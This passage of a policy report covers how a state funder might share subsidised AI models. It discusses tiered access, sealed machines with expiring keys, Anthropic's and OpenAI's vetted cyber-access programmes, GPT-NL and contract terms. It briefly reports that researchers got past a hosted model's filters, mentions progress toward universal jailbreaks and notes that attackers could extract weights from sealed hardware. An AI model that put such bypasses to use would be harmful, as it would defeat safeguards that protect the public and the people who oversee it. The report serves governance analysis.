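Developers could share their training methods, including which mixtures of data worked, how they kept training runs from failing and which experiments wasted money. If ten companies each planned to spend ¥100 million on the same experiment, doing it once would save ¥900 million. As with a chip process, recipients would still need expensive equipment to use the results. That limits misuse, but if the methods were public, well-funded foreign competitors could benefit as much as Japanese ones.

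Companies could use the same data tools without showing each other their data, which would suit manufacturers whose data is too confidential to share. These tools include software that removes personal details from factory recordings, puts data from different robots into one format, or filters dangerous material from training text.

A common set of tests could measure how often a robot model overlooks a person, or whether fine-tuning has weakened its refusals. SEMATECH similarly tested new manufacturing equipment for its members. Shared tests would also make models from different developers easier to compare. The funder should keep some questions secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass, and restrict access to tests that contain dangerous information.

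Of the three, the case for sharing is strongest for evaluations, because they make every model safer to use, whether or not its weights are public. Any programme's funder could require developers to share them. AIST's exploration track would be a natural place to develop them, since AIST already works with outside research institutions.

But early-stage sharing mainly helps companies that train models. A parts manufacturer with 50 employees needs a working model, either as weights or through a hosting service, and can do little with a better training method. GENIAC's know-how rule therefore suits a programme that supports several developers, while P26013 has to offer some form of access to the finished model to reach factories.

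| | Biotechnology data | Consortium results | Weights under a release condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is shared | The reference genome; patients' genetic and medical data | Manufacturing methods, equipment tests and know-how | A working model that recipients can alter |
| Who receives it | Anyone, for the reference genome; approved researchers, for patients' data | Members first; sometimes other firms under licence | Domestic firms or anyone, depending on the condition |
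| Delay | 24 hours for assembled sequence; until approval for patients' data | Up to two years for non-members under SEMATECH's first rules | Set by the funder; P26013 aims for a model every year |
| Can access be withdrawn? | Not for public data; easily on a hosted platform; after download, only if users comply | A licence can end, but engineers keep what they have learned | Only if recipients comply; in practice never after open release |
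| Safety review | A committee reviews each request for patients' data | Limits on foreign access in some schemes; no routine check for misuse | None in P26013's published terms; a funder could require tests of altered copies |

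## Tiered access as an alternative condition

A funder can let firms use a model without giving every firm the weights. Under tiered access, each user's level of access depends on what they need, how thoroughly they have been vetted and how risky the model is. A funding contract could promise every eligible domestic firm some form of access, but leave the form open until tests have shown what the model can do.

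### Six levels of access

Each step down the table gives a firm more freedom and leaves the developer and the state with less control.

| Level | What a domestic firm can do | What the developer or state can see and stop | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted queries | Ask questions and connect its own software | The host sees every request, and can block it, close the account or withdraw the model | Chips and filters for the host; fees for the firm, which also has to send its data out |
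| Hosted fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to its own data | The host sees the training data and the tuned model, and can refuse either, though screening misses some harmful data | As above, plus a safety test of each tuned version |
| Weights inside state-run or sealed computing | Run and fine-tune the full model without being able to take a copy away | A state-run centre can log use and stop it at once; the keeper of a sealed machine's keys can stop it when the current key expires | A secure data centre, or special hardware at each firm |
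| Weights to vetted firms | Anything the licence allows and, technically, anything at all | Only what the firm reports or an inspector finds; stopping depends on the firm | Vetting and inspections for the state; chips and security for the firm |
| Delayed open release | Use one of the restricted levels first, then the weights without limits | As at the restricted level until publication; nothing afterwards | Hosting or vetting during the delay; a wait for firms that need their own copy |
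| Immediate open release | Everything, without applying | Nothing | Almost nothing for the state to administer; victims bear the cost of any misuse |

In a state-run centre, a firm logs in to a secure server, brings its data, and fine-tunes and runs the model there. It can take out answers and test scores, but the operator blocks any export of the weights. Suppose 200 firms each need a four-chip server like Pegatron's for one week of fine-tuning a year. If the servers are busy half the time, eight would be enough, and their 32 chips are about 0.1% of the 27,500 processors that Noetra plans to install. Training can need several times as many chips as running the same model, but even ten times as many would come to about 1%. Giving each firm a permanent server for everyday use would take 800 chips, or 3%.

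A sealed machine stands in the firm's own building, and the factory's data stays on it. It works roughly like this:

1. The machine stores the weights in encrypted form.
2. When it starts, its chip signs a record of the software it is about to run and sends the record to a key server, which the developer or the state controls.
3. The key server checks the record against a list of approved software and, if it matches, sends back a key that works for a limited time.
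4. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory, where the firm's staff cannot read them.

The state can withdraw the model by refusing to issue new keys. If keys last 30 days and renewal dates are spread evenly, half the machines will have lost the model after 15 days and all of them after 30. This is much slower than switching off a hosted service, but more reliable than asking 200 firms to delete a file. Firms hold no readable copy, so they cannot simply run the weights with other software. A skilled attacker with physical access to the machine might still extract them, and a robot's small computer may lack the kind of chip this scheme needs.

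Under delayed open release, a funder can tie publication to a date or to an event, such as the appearance of a free model that does equally well on a test of dangerous abilities. An event is usually the better trigger, because a date in a contract signed two years earlier is only a guess about how fast other developers will progress.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a restricted access programme for Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In April 2026 the company gave hosted access, without the weights, only to named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use the model for defence, mainly by scanning their own code and open-source code. Anthropic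 committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the project's first weeks. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

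Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Human experts checked 1,752 of them and found that about 91% were real and 62% were in fact high or critical.

Repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May, 75 of 530 serious flaws (14%) that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers had a patch. Many of the reports were only a few weeks old, and some patches may have gone uncounted. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports less often.

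Restricting a dangerous model gives defenders a head start, which helps only to the extent that they can use it. A state that withholds the weights of a cyber model for six months should therefore also pay people to fix the vulnerabilities the model finds. Anthropic has taken steps towards this. It gave $4 million to open-source security groups at the launch, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a later fund of $35 million in credits for organizations that help maintainers.

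In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also gained access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, Project Glasswing had reached about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

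### One set of weights, two models

To reach more people, Anthropic offered its next model in two versions, the general Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards that separate them. Filters on Fable 5 screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by distillation. When a request triggers a filter, an older, weaker model answers instead and the user is notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early use, though the filters also caught some harmless requests and, at launch, most questions about biology.

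Tiered access depends on hosting. If Anthropic had to release the weights of Fable 5, every recipient would in effect have Mythos 5, because the filters that distinguish the two models run on the host's computers. A funder that requires release therefore gives up the option of offering a safer version to most firms and a less restricted one to a few, unless the developer can build a lasting difference into the weights. The evidence on altered copies suggests that developers can't do this reliably.

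### Vetting in practice

When Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic still limited it to a small set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company widened access in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now has three tiers:

- **Defense Access** is for work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malware. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
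- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that test security by attacking systems with permission. It allows up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- **Specialized Access** is for tests of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no deadline. Existing Glasswing members are moving to this tier.

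Higher tiers have stricter conditions. A red team must confirm that it runs background checks, uses devices the organisation controls, limits outgoing network traffic and has phishing-resistant logins. Everyone in the programme must accept some data retention, although organisations that already have an exemption can keep that exemption for internal use. Approval covers only a firm's own systems. A firm needs a second approval to work for clients, and it cannot yet sell a product that lets customers query the model themselves.

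OpenAI runs a similar programme, and its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the access levels differ. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on a published flaw. With access for verified defenders, it wrote one for a test machine but would not aim it at a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, also built a tool to target a live website. It was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the vetting controls what users may do with the model more than how capable the model is. Approval is not automatic, and the factors listed in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* include the applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely.

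A state could copy much from these programmes, such as seat limits and different deadlines for different risks. They are less useful as a substitute for the state's own scheme. For example, a Japanese power company that wants Anthropic's highest tier has to wait for a review that involves a foreign government.

### The Dutch model with a controlled licence

GPT-NL, a publicly funded Dutch language model, is an example of giving weights to known users. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, is developing it with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* puts the public budget at €13.5 million.

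The developers publish the source code openly but supply the weights only under a controlled licence. TNO explains that this lets them know who uses the model and tell those users about changes. Most "open" models instead have public weights and private training code.

Users do not have to send their data anywhere. The GPT-NL (2026) team promotes the model for use on an organisation's own premises, including with confidential government material. The national library instead tried it on the Dutch supercomputer Snellius, using out-of-copyright newspapers, books and magazines, according to CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL*. This is fairly close to the state-run centre described above, since the institution, model and computer are all public, but the library does not have a manufacturer's trade secrets to protect.

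It is too early to judge the GPT-NL licence. A beta version came out in February 2026, a few organisations have tested it, and the developers expected to launch the public version at the end of the year. GPT-NL is also a modest model, so it remains unclear whether the arrangement would work for weights that criminals or foreign competitors badly want.

### How to assign a model to a tier

None of these programmes has a general rule for deciding how open a model should be. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose one based on tests. Evaluators would test what a model can do in specific threat scenarios, such as an attack on a power network, and compare the results with safety thresholds. The developer would have to show that the planned release was safe enough.

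There are three possible outcomes:

- **Open release**, which they expect to remain right for most models.
- **Restricted access**, for a frontier model that crosses a threshold but offers clear scientific benefits. Credentialed researchers could download it, or work with it in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can use the model without touching the weights.
- **No release**, if nobody can make release safe.

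A model's tier could change, since better watermarks or tracing might later make it safe to openly release a model that now belongs in the restricted tier.

Özcan and colleagues would leave it to government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They suggest using a safety case, a document that states exactly what the developer claims about a model's safety and gives the evidence and reasoning for those claims. They would prefer formal international standards but expect these to take too long.

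Without thresholds, two honest evaluators could put the same model in different tiers. The restricted tier also suits manufacturers poorly, because it is meant for researchers and applicants must answer questions about scientific benefit. Özcan and colleagues recommend UK Biobank's vetting as an example for this tier, but UK Biobank has since found its participants' data on sale, in April 2026.

A funder could fill the gaps by basing access on how much risk the model adds to that from models whose weights are already public. Testers alter copies of the subsidised model to be as harmful as possible and compare them with similarly altered copies of the public models. If the subsidised model adds little risk of any type of harm, there is no safety reason to withhold its weights. If it adds a moderate amount, the weights go only to vetted firms or onto sealed machines. If it could help someone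 cause mass casualties or cripple essential services, the host keeps the weights, and if the host's filters are also too weak, nobody outside the testing teams gets access. The worst result decides the tier, so a model that is harmless in biology but dangerous in cyberattacks counts as dangerous. The funder should repeat the comparison every six months or so, since the public models will have improved.

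### Who controls the gate

Any restricted tier gives someone the power to choose between firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The first named partners included some of the world's largest companies, whose smaller rivals had to do without it. Anthropic also sells its own code scanner, Claude Security, so it decides on applications from companies that may compete with it.

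Clear criteria reduce the problem. Under the October rules, a small security-testing firm without industry accreditation can qualify for red-team work if it has existed for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can show recent work. This is much fairer than access by invitation. But the AI company still decides who gets access, and it can narrow or withdraw that access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

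A public funder can go further by publishing its reasons for refusals and letting applicants appeal to someone outside the developer. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might be best placed to host large cybersecurity projects of this kind. In Japan, NEDO should decide who gets access, because Noetra's 44 investors include companies whose competitors would apply. Even with these safeguards, a new firm without a track record will find it harder to get access than an established one. Open release avoids this problem, which is a good reason not to restrict a model that adds little risk.

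### Factory data, offline machines and slow decisions

The objection that confidential data would have to leave the factory is strong against offering only hosted access but much weaker against tiered access, because sealed machines and vetted copies both keep the data on site. Hosts can also offer compromises, such as Anthropic's plan to let some organisations store the data it requires for monitoring in cloud systems those organisations control.

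Offline machines are harder to accommodate. A sealed server can run a production line without the internet while its key is valid, so a factory with unreliable connections might need a key that lasts six months. The state could then take up to six months to withdraw the model. A mobile robot can't depend on even a nearby sealed server, because the wireless link may fail. Its maker needs to put weights in the robot itself, preferably those of a small model derived from the original, and the state has to rely on vetting the maker.

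How much time vetting can take depends on the tier. A company that spends two years developing a robot can wait two weeks, but a hospital in the middle of a cyberattack cannot wait two days, so likely users of an emergency service should apply beforehand. While Anthropic reviews applications for its higher tiers, it gives applicants a lower tier if they qualify, and a state could do the same with hosted access. The workload is also manageable, since reviewing 200 firms at two working days each would take 400 days, or about two full-time reviewers for a year.

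### When hosted safeguards fail

Fable 5's filters, which Amazon's researchers got past in June, had done well in earlier tests. A public bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak, a method that disables all of a model's safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and expects someone to find universal ones eventually. It aims to make them hard to find, watch for their use and stop attacks quickly.

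Hosting does not make a model safe, but it lets the host fix a failure for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. Nobody can do that once attackers have the weights.

Vetted accounts also become targets, because an account with few filters is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one. The strictest login rules should therefore apply to the most trusted users. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived access keys even in its lowest tier, since a thief could keep using one unnoticed. These measures will still be insufficient for some models. If one bypass could lead to thousands of deaths, the host should not offer the capability involved to outside users at all.

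### Terms for a funding contract

A funder has the most influence before it signs. Six terms would cover most of the safety problems that a subsidised model raises:

1. **Tests before each payment.** The developer gives independent testers the weights and enough time to alter them. The next instalment depends on completing the tests. In Japan these could accompany the yearly stage gate, where NEDO already has outside experts judge the performance of the models that firms are to receive.
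2. **Release according to the result.** The contract lists the levels of access and the result that leads to each. It also says who decides when testers disagree.
3. **Security for recipients.** A firm gets a copy only after it has met the security level for that model. Anthropic mostly asks organisations to attest to their own controls, which is quick but easy to abuse. Inspecting a random sample of recipients would make false statements riskier.
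4. **A register of derivatives.** Before using or passing on a derivative, a firm enters the file's hash, its parent model and its safety scores.
5. **Incident reports.** The developer and all recipients report injuries, serious near misses, leaks and bypassed safeguards to the same office, which can warn the others.
6. **Repayment.** The developer returns part of the money if it hides test results, skips a test or refuses to provide access that the contract requires.

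Payment should depend on doing the tests properly, and the developer should get the same amount whether the result is open release or hosted access only. If a developer earned ¥10 billion more when its model qualified for release, it would have a reason to search less thoroughly for dangerous abilities. For the same reason, a developer should have to repay the money for concealment but not for a bad score.

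The terms can also conflict with a promise to recipients. NEDO has told Japanese firms to expect weights every year, but if the contract makes release depend on test results, they would sometimes not receive them. The funder can partly make up for this by guaranteeing hosted access whenever it withholds the weights for safety reasons.

### What leverage remains once the money is spent

A developer has a financial reason to keep its promises as long as breaking them would lose it more, in payments still due and expected repayment, than it would gain. Suppose a company has a ¥100 billion contract and could earn an extra ¥15 billion by refusing to share its final model. While ¥40 billion is still due, refusing would lose it more than it gained. After the last payment, only the repayment clause is left. If the clause covers ¥30 billion and the company thinks the state has a 40% chance of enforcing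 it, the expected cost of refusing is ¥12 billion, so refusing becomes profitable. If the state had held back ¥5 billion until the company delivered the model, the expected cost would be ¥17 billion, enough to make it cooperate.

A right to repayment is also worth little if the developer has spent all its money on chips and salaries. That could happen with a new company such as Noetra, so a funder might ask the main shareholders for a guarantee. A deposited copy of the weights is better protection, because the state can provide access itself even if the developer goes bankrupt.

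The EU's contest has a different problem because the winner gets supercomputer time instead of cash and can't return hours it has used. The operators could release the hours in four batches, each after a test, and the contract could set a price per hour for any repayment.

Oversight needs funding after the subsidy ends. A robot may run for ten years after the last payment, and during that time somebody has to keep the register, read incident reports and correct faults. If Japan set aside 1% of a ¥1 trillion programme, it would have ¥10 billion, or ¥1 billion a year for ten years. The state can also withhold next year's model from a careless recipient, but only while new models are still being produced. After an open release, the state can still penalise the developer for breaking the contract, but it has no leverage over the people who downloaded the weights.

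### Three models compared

The two approaches would treat some subsidised models almost identically and others very differently.

| Model | With a fixed release condition | With tiered access |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's robot model | Domestic release of at least one model a year | Weights to vetted firms, with a register; sealed machines or hosting if a later model proves dangerous |
| The EU's model with 400 billion weights | Open release, promised before training | Open release after tests, unless altered copies add serious risk |
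| A hypothetical model with leading cyber ability | Loss of control on release, or later through a leak | Hosted access with filters for most users and fewer filters for vetted defenders |

**Japan's robot model.** If Noetra's first model only matches freely available ones, publishing its weights should add very little to misuse. NEDO could publish them on safety grounds alone, so tiered access would allow more openness than the current plan does. The domestic limit would have to be justified by industrial policy.

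The risk of accidents is a better reason to keep track of who receives the weights, since NEDO could use a register to warn recipients about a faulty version. Giving weights to vetted firms therefore suits this model well, and it is close to what NEDO has promised. The main change would be making each release depend on tests. If the 2029 or 2031 model had unusual abilities that could be used for weapons, NEDO could move the full version to sealed machines and let robot makers export only small models derived from it.

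In June 2026 the EU chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build a general model covering all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The terms in Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* require at least 400 billion weights and an open release of the weights and architecture. The EU therefore committed to openness before anyone could test the model.

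Requiring the weights to be released will probably prove safe, because free models with 753 billion and 1 trillion weights already exist and others will follow before EUROPA finishes. But a general model can become dangerous without special training. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill in coding and reasoning. EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs the EU's supercomputers, also wants the winning model to adapt to many fields.

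EU law might require a risk assessment anyway. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At six operations per weight per token, a model that uses all 400 billion weights for every token would reach that threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens. The contest calls for designs such as mixture-of-experts, which use only some of the weights for each token. If the model used a tenth of them, it would need about 42 trillion tokens. EUROPA's model could thus be above or below the threshold. If it is above, the consortium must assess and reduce the risks, and that duty could conflict with its promise to publish. A clause allowing a delay after a bad test result would resolve the conflict, and the EU would lose a few weeks if the result was good.

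Suppose a state pays for a model that does as well as the strongest American models in simulated cyberattacks. Releasing its weights would give attackers that ability immediately, before defenders had fixed many of the flaws the model could find. Attackers might otherwise get it four to seven months later.

Domestic release would be only somewhat safer. If each of 200 recipients had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak within six months would be about 10%. The true figure would probably be higher, since foreign intelligence agencies would be trying to steal such a valuable model.

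Tiered access gives a clearly better result here. The public would get a filtered version of the model, while hospitals, utilities and software maintainers would get one with fewer restrictions. Small organisations could hire a vetted security company to use the less restricted version for them. Once free models caught up, the state could test the subsidised model again, but it still would not require release of the weights if the model's ability to assist serious cyberattacks exceeded an agreed ceiling.

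Firms' security teams would also lose less than robot makers from not having the weights, because they usually work online and most can do their jobs through a hosted service. Nuclear plants and other sites that keep their control systems off the internet are exceptions, but a few sealed machines running the model could serve them.
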